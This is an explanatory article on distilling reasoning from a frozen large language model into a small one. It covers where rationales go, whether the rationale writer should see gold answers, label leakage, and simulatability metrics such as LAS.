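# Training a small model on the reasoning text of a frozen large model

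## What does training a small model on a frozen model's reasoning involve?

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, usually using a very large body of text. T5-base, a small model common in experiments on this subject, has 220 million parameters, while GPT-3, which generated the explanations in some of those experiments, has 175 billion. Larger models tend to do better on hard questions but need more memory and computing time for each answer.

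Training a small model on a frozen model's reasoning aims to keep some of the large model's better performance at a lower cost. Researchers have the large model write out reasons for answers to questions in a dataset. They then train the small model for the single task of answering such questions, using those texts as extra training material. "Frozen" means that the large model's parameters never change.

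Researchers prompt the large model, which means they put directions or worked examples into the text it receives and leave its parameters unchanged. They then fine-tune the small model, changing its parameters by continuing its training on examples of one task.

The fine-tuning is supervised, meaning that each example pairs an input with a gold label, the answer that the dataset records as correct. Training adjusts the small model to reduce its loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the gold label. If training raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the loss falls from about 2.3 to about 0.5. Researchers then measure the model's accuracy, the share of questions outside its training data for which it picks the gold label.

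A rationale is text that gives reasons or steps leading to an answer. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, describe such data as what a person would say if asked why an example has its label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, distinguish free-text rationales from extractive ones, which are highlighted words from the input. Highlighting isn't enough for commonsense questions because the missing knowledge isn't in the question, so the rationales here are free text. A rationale need not record how a model actually reached its answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, point out that "small" and "large" are relative terms, and the same model can be either.

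### One question, from prompt to prediction

For the question "What do people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen?", the choices are a shirt pocket, a calligrapher's hand, an inkwell, a desk drawer and a blotter. The gold label is "blotter".

In *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a small model reads rationales written by GPT-NeoX, a large model with 20 billion parameters. The prompt for GPT-NeoX contains seven worked examples, each with a question, its choices, the correct answer and a short rationale by a human annotator. In an example about a pen, the rationale is "Blotting paper absorbs liquids like ink well." The prompt ends with a new question that has one of its choices filled in as the answer, and GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for that choice.

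Suppose the pen question is now the new question, and another has replaced it among the examples. The large model receives it five times, each time with a different choice, and returns five rationales. *TinyThinker* (2024), a later paper on transferring reasoning to small models, gives five rationales for this same question, including that a shirt pocket may catch ink by accident, an inkwell stores ink, and a blotter soaks up the excess. Its rationales for the wrong choices are explicit arguments against them. The prompt in *PINTO* calls for support for every choice, so the rationale for a wrong one is more likely to be irrelevant. On a question about where to put leftover cake, the large model's rationale for "oven" was that people bake cakes in ovens.

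The small model, T5-base, takes the question, the choices and one rationale as a single string, and scores how likely the choice matching that rationale is to be the answer. It does the same for the other four rationales, and a standard formula turns the five scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, the loss pushes up the probability of "blotter". After training, the model predicts the choice with the highest probability.

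Label leakage, where a rationale's wording gives away the label, makes it hard to measure how useful rationales are. For example, one of the rationales mentions a thing designed to absorb ink, which may leave the small model little to work out.

The pen question comes from CommonsenseQA, one of five question-answering datasets that recur in this research:

- CommonsenseQA has 12,247 questions with five choices each. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, had paid workers write them around related concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. An earlier release has three choices per question, so accuracies on the two releases aren't comparable.
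- OpenBookQA has 5,957 elementary science questions with four choices each. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, supply a "book" of 1,326 facts with it, and a typical question needs one fact from the book (metal conducts heat) plus some common knowledge (steel is a metal).
- StrategyQA has yes/no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated, such as whether a pear would sink in water. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced it, pairs each question with a breakdown into steps and supporting paragraphs from Wikipedia.
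- QASC has 9,980 school science questions with eight choices each, by the count in *Knowledge Fusion and Semantic Knowledge Ranking for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020). Each takes two facts, which *QASC* (2019) identifies. In an example from *Best of Both Worlds* (2022), uneven heating of air produces wind, and wind can produce electricity.
- QuaRel has 2,771 short story questions about how quantities depend on one another (a rougher surface means more friction). Tafjord, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *QuaRel*, cover 19 kinds of quantity.

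### Where the rationale goes

In the pen example, the rationale was part of the small model's input. It could instead be part of the target, the output that the small model learns to produce. Hase and Bansal use this distinction to classify work in the field. An input rationale can be kept or dropped after training, and a target rationale may or may not come before the label, which gives four arrangements. They differ most in what has to run when someone asks the finished system a new question.

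| Arrangement | What the small model trains on | What runs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale as input, in training and use | Question and rationale in; "blotter" out | The large model writes rationales, then the small model predicts |
| Rationale as input, in training only | Question and rationale in; "blotter" out | The small model, on the question alone |
| Explain-first training | Question in; rationale, then "blotter" out | The small model, which writes a whole rationale before the label |
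| Label-first training, or a separate output | Question in; "blotter", then rationale out (or each as its own output) | The small model, which stops after the label |

If the small model still needs a rationale as input after training, the large model has to stay in service for as long as the system does, a drawback that Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) raise in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. When each answer choice gets its own rationale, the 20-billion-parameter model must write five rationales for a five-choice question before the 220-million-parameter model can answer it. In return, the rationales supply knowledge about the particular question that the small model's own parameters may not contain. A researcher can also alter a rationale and see whether the answer changes.

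Dropping the rationale after training avoids that extra work, but the small model then receives inputs of a kind it did not train on, a mismatch Hase and Bansal warn about. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives some idea of the effect. Its small model, BERT, scored 63.8% on the development set of the three-choice release of CommonsenseQA without explanations, 65.5% with human explanations in training only, and 72.6% with a language model's explanations in both training and use. The last two results differ both in who wrote the explanations and in whether the model had them at prediction time, so the seven-point gap does not isolate the effect of the mismatch. Human explanations in both training and use gave 89.8%, but the people who wrote them had seen the correct answers.

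When the rationale is a target, the small model learns to write it. This process is usually called distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small model as the student. The large model writes a rationale for each training question and is not used after that. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) compares putting the same rationale before the label with putting it after, and uses a marker around the label so that a program can find it.

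Under explain-first training, the student has to write its whole rationale before it gives the label. This adds dozens of tokens to an answer that could otherwise be one token long, and the label depends on the rationale, including any mistakes in it. With label-first training, the label doesn't depend on a rationale the student has written. The student can also stop after the label, so a prediction takes the same amount of compute as one from a model trained without rationales.

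Hsieh and colleagues also avoid the need to generate a rationale at inference, but they do it by training the student to produce labels and rationales as separate outputs. They train the same parameters on both tasks, using a prefix before the question to indicate which output to produce and a weight to set how much the rationale errors count. At inference they use only the label prefix. Any benefit from the rationales under this scheme, or under label-first training, must come through the parameters, since the student never has to write a rationale to answer a question. Li and colleagues train a model both to answer directly and to explain first, then use only its direct answers.

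### From human explanations to prompted ones

Researchers trained models on human-written explanations before today's large models existed to write them. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had more than 6,000 crowd workers explain the labels in a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, a premise about a man leaning over a pickup truck entails the hypothesis that a man is touching a truck. Training on the explanations did not improve accuracy. A model that predicted a label and then explained it scored 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same design without explanations. Models that explained first and predicted the label from the explanation alone scored under 82%.

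A year later, Rajani and colleagues collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned one language model to write similar ones, and gave its output to a second model as input. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) fine-tuned three models for natural language inference, one to argue for each label, and used a separate model to choose between the arguments. The five rationales for the fountain pen derive from this approach. Results elsewhere were mostly discouraging. Hase and Bansal reviewed the work that used natural-language explanations as targets and found that none of it had improved accuracy on the task itself.

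*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models could supply rationales without fine-tuning. Given a handful of worked examples with the steps written out (eight for most of the arithmetic tests), a large model wrote its own steps for new questions. Performance improved only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

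That made large models attractive as a source of explanations for training small ones. Instead of paying for half a million explanations, Li and colleagues wrote seven for each dataset and had GPT-3 generate the rest. Training methods that had brought no improvement with crowd workers' explanations now raised T5-base's accuracy on all three datasets, CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, by a modest 0.5 to 2.5 points or so.

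### Why the large model stays frozen

The plainest reason to freeze the large model is cost. At two bytes per parameter, a 175-billion-parameter model takes 350 gigabytes of memory just to load, the same minimum Hsieh and colleagues gave in 2023 for serving one. Fine-tuning all its parameters takes several times more memory, because the training program must store additional numbers for each one. Wang and colleagues considered even their 20-billion-parameter model too expensive to fine-tune, but not to prompt. A frozen model can also serve many tasks at once, with a different prompt for each.

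Researchers often have to leave the large model frozen because they don't have its parameters. Li and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which accepts text and returns text. Users of such an API can change the model's parameters only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service.

The remaining reason to freeze the rationale writer is to keep it from learning shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the gold labels in one dataset but have little to do with the task. In natural language inference, Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a model that sees only the hypothesis, and so can't judge how it relates to the premise, still picks the correct label out of three 67% of the time. On OpenBookQA, where guessing gives 25%, Mihaylov and colleagues got up to 48% from simple models, one of which ignored the question text. A rationale writer fine-tuned on such data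 could learn these patterns and pass them on in its text, and Wang and colleagues freeze theirs partly to prevent this. Because the small model trains on the same questions and can still learn the shortcuts from them directly, they add a separate training measure to counter that.

Because the large model is frozen, it cannot adapt its rationales to the small model. When the small model gets a question wrong, the loss updates only the small model's parameters. If the small model learns poorly from long rationales, or needs a step that they leave out, the large model will keep writing them the same way. Any fitting of the rationales to the small model therefore has to happen through the wording of the prompt and the choice of which finished rationales to keep. Keeping the large model's writing separate from the small model's training also has some merit. Kumar and Talukdar fine-tuned the models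 that wrote their rationales, but trained them separately from the model that read them, because writers trained to raise the reader's accuracy might produce degenerate text that improves the score and explains nothing.

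## How are the rationales written, and should the writer see the answer?

To produce rationales, researchers usually prompt the large model with each training question, discard the rationales that reach a wrong answer, and decide what to do about the questions it failed. Researchers disagree most about the last step. The easy fix is to show the large model the gold label, which the dataset already contains, and ask for a rationale that reaches it. In mathematics, training on these answer-conditioned rationales can badly damage a model. On multiple-choice questions the evidence is mixed, and some of it favors showing the answer.

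### From prompt to training set

The prompt often opens with a few worked examples. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used ten for CommonsenseQA, each with the rationale before the answer. They took the questions from Wei and colleagues, fixed one wrong answer and made the rationales refer more explicitly to the relevant knowledge. The model continues the pattern. When asked what can carry a small dog, it wrote that the answer must be something that can carry a small dog, that baskets are designed to hold things, and that the answer is therefore "basket".

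Newer models can write rationales from an instruction alone. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues tell DeepSeek V4 to choose an option letter and print nothing else, then train small models on the reasoning it generates before the letter.

The same prompt can yield many different rationales. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Zelikman and colleagues kept it low. At higher temperatures, their model more often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and training on those rationales gave worse results.

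A program then compares each rationale's final answer with the gold label and discards the mismatches. This filter doesn't test the reasoning, so its value depends on how hard the answer is to guess. Suppose a large model knows the answers to half the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With two possible labels, lucky guesses make up a third of the rationales that pass. With five choices they make up a sixth, and when the answer could be any number, they make up almost none. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes/no tasks yield many poor rationales for this reason, and they had no way to filter them out. Even with five choices, some of their model's rationales were on topic but gave no reason for the answer.

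*Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) varied the share of correct rationales in the training data and found that the student's accuracy rose with that share, then leveled off, so an imperfect filter can still be useful. More diverse rationales also helped.

Dropping the questions the large model got wrong is simple but removes many of the hardest ones from the training set. Sampling again may eventually produce a correct answer, but ten attempts take about ten times as long as one. PINTO avoids the problem by requesting a rationale for every answer choice, so its large model doesn't need the gold label. Most other methods that generate rationales for failed questions do so by showing the model the gold label.

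### Showing the label to the writer

STaR popularized the practice of showing the writer the correct answer after it fails a question. Its model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, both writes the rationales and trains on them, so the writer isn't frozen, but the same step works with a separate large model. The program marks the correct choice in the prompt and has GPT-J write another rationale. If the new rationale ends at the right answer, it joins the training set with the original, unmarked question, so GPT-J trains on it as though it had found the reasoning unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization. The model ordinarily samples a rationale *r* from *p(r | x)*, where *x* is the question. In rationalization, it samples from *p(r | x, y)*, where *y* is the correct answer, and they suggest this distribution may be a better place to look for useful rationales.

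On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on labels alone, 68.8% with its own filtered rationales, and 72.5% when rationalization supplied some of the missing ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the corresponding scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. The gain from rationalization on GSM8K is too small to count for much. Rationalization supplied rationales for only 1.2% of the training questions there, compared with 8.5% for CommonsenseQA, and the GSM8K run that used it also trained for 12 more rounds.

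Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Answers*, went further and showed the gold answer for every question. Their method, TinyLLM, has two teachers with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The student learns to produce the label and each teacher's rationale as separate outputs, much as in the method of Hsieh and colleagues. Tian and colleagues expected that a teacher with the answer in front of it would write more accurate rationales. (SCOTT, another method that uses the gold answer, also changes how the teacher picks its tokens.)

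When Tian and colleagues withheld the answer from the teachers, the 780-million-parameter student lost accuracy on all six multiple-choice datasets, from 0.6 points on OpenBookQA to 3.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. This supports showing the answer, but only against a weak alternative. The teachers answered 64% and 60% of the questions correctly on average, so without the answer they would often have argued for a wrong choice, and Tian and colleagues describe no filter to remove those arguments.

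Some prompts show the label but forbid the model to mention it. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used such a prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash for seven language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark. The students had 3 to 8 billion parameters and used the rationales only in training. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student averaged 81.6, compared with 77.3 for a version trained as a plain classifier. The two 8-billion-parameter students gained a little over one point. These single runs suggest that label-aware rationales can be better than no rationales in classification. None used rationales from a teacher that hadn't seen the label, so they don't show which kind of rationale is better.

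Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, applied the idea to simulated faults in a spacecraft hinge. Each of 11 large models received a table of sensor readings and the correct diagnosis, and had to justify the diagnosis like an engineer reading the data, without saying that anyone had supplied it. A rationale then had to pass four automatic checks:

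- It has the required format.
- Every number that it cites as evidence appears in the sensor table.
- Its labels match the gold labels.
- It contains no phrase that refers to the ground truth or to labels in the prompt.

The share of rationales that passed the checks ranged from 22% to 99%, depending on the large model. The label check is easy to pass because the large model only has to copy the labels from its prompt, and none of the checks tests whether the cited numbers support the diagnosis. The best student scored 0.780 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common classes equally. A student trained on labels alone scored 0.868, but it had 8,000 labeled records, while the best student had 2,400 plus the rationales.

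A large model forbidden to mention the label can still leak it through the rest of the wording, and it can still work backward from the label.

### A controlled test in mathematics

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does, at least for mathematics. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, wrote solutions under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers sampled two solutions per problem under each prompt and kept the first with a correct final answer. They retained only the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced such a solution.

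They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on each set of solutions, with the same settings. The main runs therefore train a model on its own text, so the student is no smaller than the writer. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Test | Answer-blind training | Answer-conditioned training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
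| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training. Training on the answer-blind solutions left that score about the same, so nearly all of the 16.2-point gap comes from the harm done by training on the answer-conditioned solutions, all of which had passed the correctness filter. The gap was zero on the easiest level of MATH-500 and about 20 points on the two hardest.

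Answer-conditioned solutions tend to state the answer early and then argue toward it. Lee and colleagues measure this with the answer-first rate, which is the share of solutions that mention the gold answer in the first 20% of their reasoning. The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind set and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned set. Some answer-blind solutions presumably count as answer-first because the problem is quick to solve or the answer is a small number that turns up early anyway.

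Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned prompt reveals the answer and instructs the model to reach it, while their blind prompt does neither. To separate the two effects, they kept the answer in the prompt and changed the instruction. The original instruction to rationalize toward the answer lowered the MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. An instruction to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end lowered it by 4.3 points, and the answer-first rate fell to 36.0%. Two more neutral instructions lowered the score by 1.3 and 0.7 points. So most of the harm comes from telling the model to work toward the answer rather than from showing it the answer.

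Lee and colleagues also examined which solutions in the answer-conditioned set caused the harm. In one run, students trained only on the set's 438 answer-first solutions scored 64.2 on MATH-500, while those trained on the other 497 scored 86.2. The two groups contain different problems, but that explains little of the gap, since training on answer-blind solutions to the same problems gave scores of 94.0 and 94.8. When they deleted the line that first states the answer from each answer-first solution and trained again, the score rose to 88.8. This suggests that banning the writer from restating the answer may do more than hide where the answer came from, but nobody has yet tested that ban as a separate condition in this design.

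Length was the obvious alternative explanation, since a model that already has the answer writes less. The answer-conditioned solutions were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained a student on the shortened text. That student scored 95.0, so short training text wasn't the problem.

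The damaged student's output fits the idea that it never learned to search for an unknown answer. It trained on shorter solutions than the answer-blind student did, but wrote longer ones when tested. It failed to give a usable answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems where both finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

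*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a stronger hint. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either unaided or with a full worked solution in the prompt. The model's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2 to 90.9 after training on the unaided responses and to 65.5 after training on the guided ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to missing expressions of doubt. In a related comparison on 100 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared about 180 times per unaided response and 9 times per guided one. The guided training responses were also about a sixth as long, and the training comparison didn't control for length, so it is better evidence for the direction of Lee and colleagues' result than for its size.

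*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested whether a large model with an answer in its prompt still derives the answer itself. It replaced the gold answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one and counted how often the teacher's reasoning ended at that wrong answer. Teachers that worked from a supplied answer reached the planted one four to five times as often as teachers guided by a learned prompt. A correctness filter would catch these cases because the planted answers are wrong, but it would miss the same behavior when the supplied answer is right.

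### When the student is smaller than the writer

Lee and colleagues' main result concerns self-training, but they also tested the more usual case of training a small model on a large one's text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Qwen3-8B's answer-blind solutions and, separately, on its answer-conditioned ones. The small model averaged 85.7 on MATH-500 with the first set and 78.9 with the second, a gap of 6.9 points before rounding. The gaps in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points, which vary too much to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

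Qwen3-1.7B scored 92.6 before either kind of training, so even the answer-blind solutions made it worse, and skipping the training would have been best for this student on these 935 problems. Whether a large model's text suits a particular small model is a separate question from whether the large model saw the answer before writing it.

The effect was steadier when the writer and student were of similar size but came from different developers. Qwen3-8B students trained on solutions from Nemotron (8 billion parameters) and GLM (9 billion) had gaps of 14.8 and 10.2 points, respectively. This shows that text written by one model can harm another. When models trained on their own solutions, the gap ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models. It was larger for models whose answer-first rate rose more when they saw the answer (a correlation of 0.96). Researchers can measure that rise on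 a small sample of a large model's text before any training.

Qwen3-8B could already solve the 935 problems unaided, whereas STaR shows the answer only for problems the model failed. Lee and colleagues followed STaR's practice in another run. To a set of solutions written without seeing the answer, they added solutions to failed problems written with the answer shown, which made up 46% of the combined set. Although the additions gave the model more problems to learn from, they lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2 to 91.2 and that of a weaker 7-billion-parameter model by 1.5 points.

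### What about multiple choice and classification?

Lee and colleagues found no penalty distinguishable from zero on the two multiple-choice tests. They conclude that the harm is limited to tasks that require a derivation. If they're right, this matters a lot here, because most experiments with small models and rationales use multiple-choice questions or classification.

But the students in those tests had trained on the same mathematics solutions as before, so the result shows only that a bad habit learned from mathematics text didn't harm their ability to pick an option. The tests didn't cover training on multiple-choice questions for which the large model saw the label when it wrote the rationales.

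Goncharov and colleagues come closer, since they both trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from 14 subject areas with up to ten options each. DeepSeek V4 wrote the rationales, and the students were three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They compared five ways of generating the text:

| Method | When the large model sees the gold answer | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
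| Direct | Never | All rationales, right or wrong |
| Direct, correct only | Never | Rationales that reach the gold answer |
| Explained answer | Always | A new explanation for every question |
| Direct with explained | After a failure | Correct direct rationales, plus new explanations for failed questions |
| Corrected answer | After a failure | Correct direct rationales, plus failed ones with a correction added |

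Under the explained-answer prompt, the large model must write reasoning that reads like a fresh attempt, with natural uncertainty and self-correction, and must not hint that it had the answer. Even so, Goncharov and colleagues found that showing it the answer for every question made the students worse, while showing it only after failures helped slightly. For a corrected answer, the large model receives its own failed reasoning and continues it as though it had just noticed a mistake. In their toy example, the model multiplies the sides of a rectangle to get its perimeter, then notes that this gives the area and adds the sides instead.

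When students could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, corrected rationales gave an average accuracy of 52.49%, against 51.61% for direct ones. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, corrected rationales gave 52.65% and direct ones 52.78%. These are single runs, so the two methods are best treated as tied. The test may also have understated the benefit of correction, because Goncharov and colleagues kept only the first 8,192 characters of each rationale. A fifth of the corrected rationales were longer than that, so the cutoff probably removed some corrections from the training data.

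The harm from always showing the answer seems to conflict with TinyLLM, where the same practice helped. A likely reason is that TinyLLM's teachers often failed, and the label kept them from arguing for wrong choices. DeepSeek V4 is far stronger, so showing it every answer mostly replaces sound reasoning with justification of the given answer. MMLU-Pro also includes questions that need calculation, and Lee and colleagues would expect harm on these even when they are multiple choice.

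The best case for showing the answer after a failure comes from questions that come with supporting passages. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. Training on the model's own correct rationales gave 42.6% exact matches with the gold answer, and a STaR-style method with rationalization gave 51.0%. Training on labels alone beat both, at 56.2%, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it reached only 47.9%, compared with 61.3% for the STaR-style method.

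Their own method has a second model revise the student's drafts, with the gold answer supplied only for drafts that failed. Without those answer-assisted repairs, accuracy fell by less than a point on MuSiQue but by 6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When the second model wrote from scratch instead of revising a draft, with the same access to answers, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by 20 points. Seeing the answer does less harm here than in mathematics, perhaps because the writer can point to real evidence for it in the passages, whereas in mathematics it may have to make up a derivation.

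Nobody has run the equivalent of the 935-problem experiment for ordinary text classification, where there are only a few labels and no derivation. Showing the label probably does less harm there than in mathematics, because there is less reasoning to spoil. Rationales of any kind may also help less, since *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that prompting models to reason before classifying doesn't consistently beat asking for the label directly. Generating rationales without showing the label has a weakness too, because with so few labels, many lucky guesses pass the correctness filter.

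Whether the large model should be given the gold label also depends on how the small model uses the rationales. If the small model learns to write rationales, or uses them only in training, the large model can be given the label because it writes rationales only for training questions. If the small model is given a rationale with every new question, the large model must write those rationales without the label. A small model trained on rationales written with the label would have learned to rely on them because they always supported the right answer, but some of the new ones won't.

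## How is the usefulness of a rationale measured?

Researchers call a rationale useful if it helps an observer predict a label, adds information that the label alone doesn't carry, makes a model trained on it more accurate, or helps a person understand an answer. A rationale can do one of these without the others. "The answer is a blotter" is all an observer needs to pick the right choice for the fountain pen question, but it doesn't explain why that choice is right. A small model trained to write that sentence wouldn't gain much, because the gold label already gives it the same information. People who train small models mostly want to know whether the training will work, but most of the metrics below measure help to an observer or added information, which indicate that only indirectly.

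### Helping an observer predict a label

Simulatability measures how much better an observer predicts a label when given the rationale as well as the question. If the observer predicts 60% of the labels correctly from the questions alone and 75% with the rationales added, simulatability is 15 percentage points. The observer can be a person, but researchers often fine-tune a model such as T5-base instead because it can process thousands of rationales.

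To test whether rationales explain a model's behavior, researchers have the observer predict the model's own answer, right or wrong; to test whether they help with the task, the target is the gold label. Suppose a model answers "inkwell" to the pen question and explains that inkwells hold ink. That rationale makes the model's answer easier to predict and the gold label harder to predict, so it raises the first score and lowers the second.

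Wiegreffe and colleagues scored rationales against gold labels, because their experiments added noise to a model's input until its output broke down into text that no observer could predict. They note that a gold-label score can fall below zero, whereas a score against the model's own answer shouldn't as long as each rationale supports that answer. A low gold-label score is also ambiguous, since the writer may explain badly or explain wrong answers well. On the three-choice release of CommonsenseQA, human explanations scored 21.3 points. Rationales from a T5-base model that wrote them without choosing an answer scored −12.1, and those from one that produced a label and a rationale together scored −6.2.

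### How a rationale can lower accuracy

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar drop on the five-choice release. T5-base got 57.0% right from the question and choices alone. The researchers fine-tuned a second T5-base to write rationales, using CoS-E, the human explanations collected by Rajani and colleagues, and a third to answer questions with the generated rationales in its input. The third model scored 43.9%, a simulatability of −13.1. When they trained the rationale writer on ECQA, a more carefully collected set of human explanations for the same questions, the score was 44.6%. These results show that poor rationales can lower the accuracy of a model that reads them, but they don't show how well a frozen large model would do, because all the rationales came from a model with 220 million parameters.

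The same reader model scored 76.7% when given human CoS-E explanations at test time, so it had learned to use rationales. However, it followed bad rationales as readily as good ones. This is likely because it was trained on rationales for questions the writer model had also trained on, where the writer could come close to the human explanations. The reader would have learned to rely on these rationales, and then received less reliable ones for new questions at test time.

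Simply adding a rationale to the input can also lower a model's accuracy. The T5-base model trained without rationales fell from 57.0% to 46.1% when human explanations were added to the questions. On QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about how quantities affect one another, a model trained the same way fell from 70.9% to 38.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The text added to those questions was a relevant general statement, such as that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. A low score may therefore only mean that the observer never trained on inputs in that form.

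### Why label leakage spoils the measure

High scores can also be misleading. One member of Sun's team sorted all 1,221 CoS-E explanations in the development set by whether they leaked the answer and whether they supplied background knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of a T5-base model trained with CoS-E explanations for every question.

| What the explanation does | Share of explanations | Accuracy with it |
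|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer and supplies background knowledge | 6.7% | 97.6% |
| Leaks the answer only | 44.8% | 96.3% |
| Supplies background knowledge only | 4.8% | 71.2% |
| Neither | 43.7% | 58.0% |

Once an explanation leaks the answer, the knowledge in it barely affects the score. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one explanation reads in full "discount shop retail shop". Many of the explanations in the bottom row are filler. One sentence about rivers and valleys, apparently a default entry, accounts for 119 of the 1,221 explanations.

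Background knowledge without leakage does seem to help, though by less than the paper reports. Sun and colleagues found that training with only 5% of the rationales raised accuracy on those 59 explanations from 40.7% to 59.9%, a 47% improvement. But the 40.7% comes from a model that was given rationales in its input without having trained on any, which lowered accuracy by 11 points on the full set, so some of the improvement is recovery from that drop.

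Leakage can come from the order of sentences as well as from their wording. ECQA explanations always discuss the correct choice before the wrong ones. A model trained with 5% of them in that order scored 93.9% on explanations in the same order and 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences. They recommend shuffling the sentences before any training.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

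*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a correction, usually called LAS, that became a standard point of comparison. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it for PINTO's rationales. The observer is a T5-base model trained to predict another model's answers. During training, the researchers sometimes hide the question and sometimes the rationale, so that the observer can predict from either or both.

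At test time the observer predicts each answer three times, from the question, from the rationale, and from the two together. If it gets the answer right from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking. For example *i*, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the observer is right with both question and rationale and 0 if it is wrong, and let *cᵢ* be the same for the question alone. The rationale's effect is *aᵢ* − *cᵢ*, which is −1, 0 or 1. LAS averages the effect within each group and then averages the two groups:

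LAS₁ = (1/*n₁*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*), over the *n₁* leaking rationales

LAS₀ = (1/*n₀*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*), over the *n₀* non-leaking rationales

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 don't leak and raise it by 5. The plain average is (80 × 30 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 25 points. LAS is (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 points, because the 20 non-leaking rationales count as much as the 80 leaking ones.

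Adjusting for leakage can reverse the ranking of two sets of explanations. One model in the study predicted an answer to each CommonsenseQA question and then explained it. With those explanations, the observer correctly predicted the model's answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human labels with human explanations. But the model's leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was −1.3, while the human score was 14.7. A design that wrote a separate explanation for every choice, as PINTO does, scored 10.3, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the human score.

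LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, even when one is much smaller than the other. By the observer's estimate, about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak, so about 3% of the e-SNLI explanations determine half the score. If every rationale leaks, *n₀* is zero and LAS is undefined.

A rationale that leaks the answer in this test may still contain useful reasoning. The observer may guess the answer because the rationale states it or because it gives good reasons for it, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in an explanation, and they separate leaking from non-leaking rationales only to keep leakage from dominating the average.

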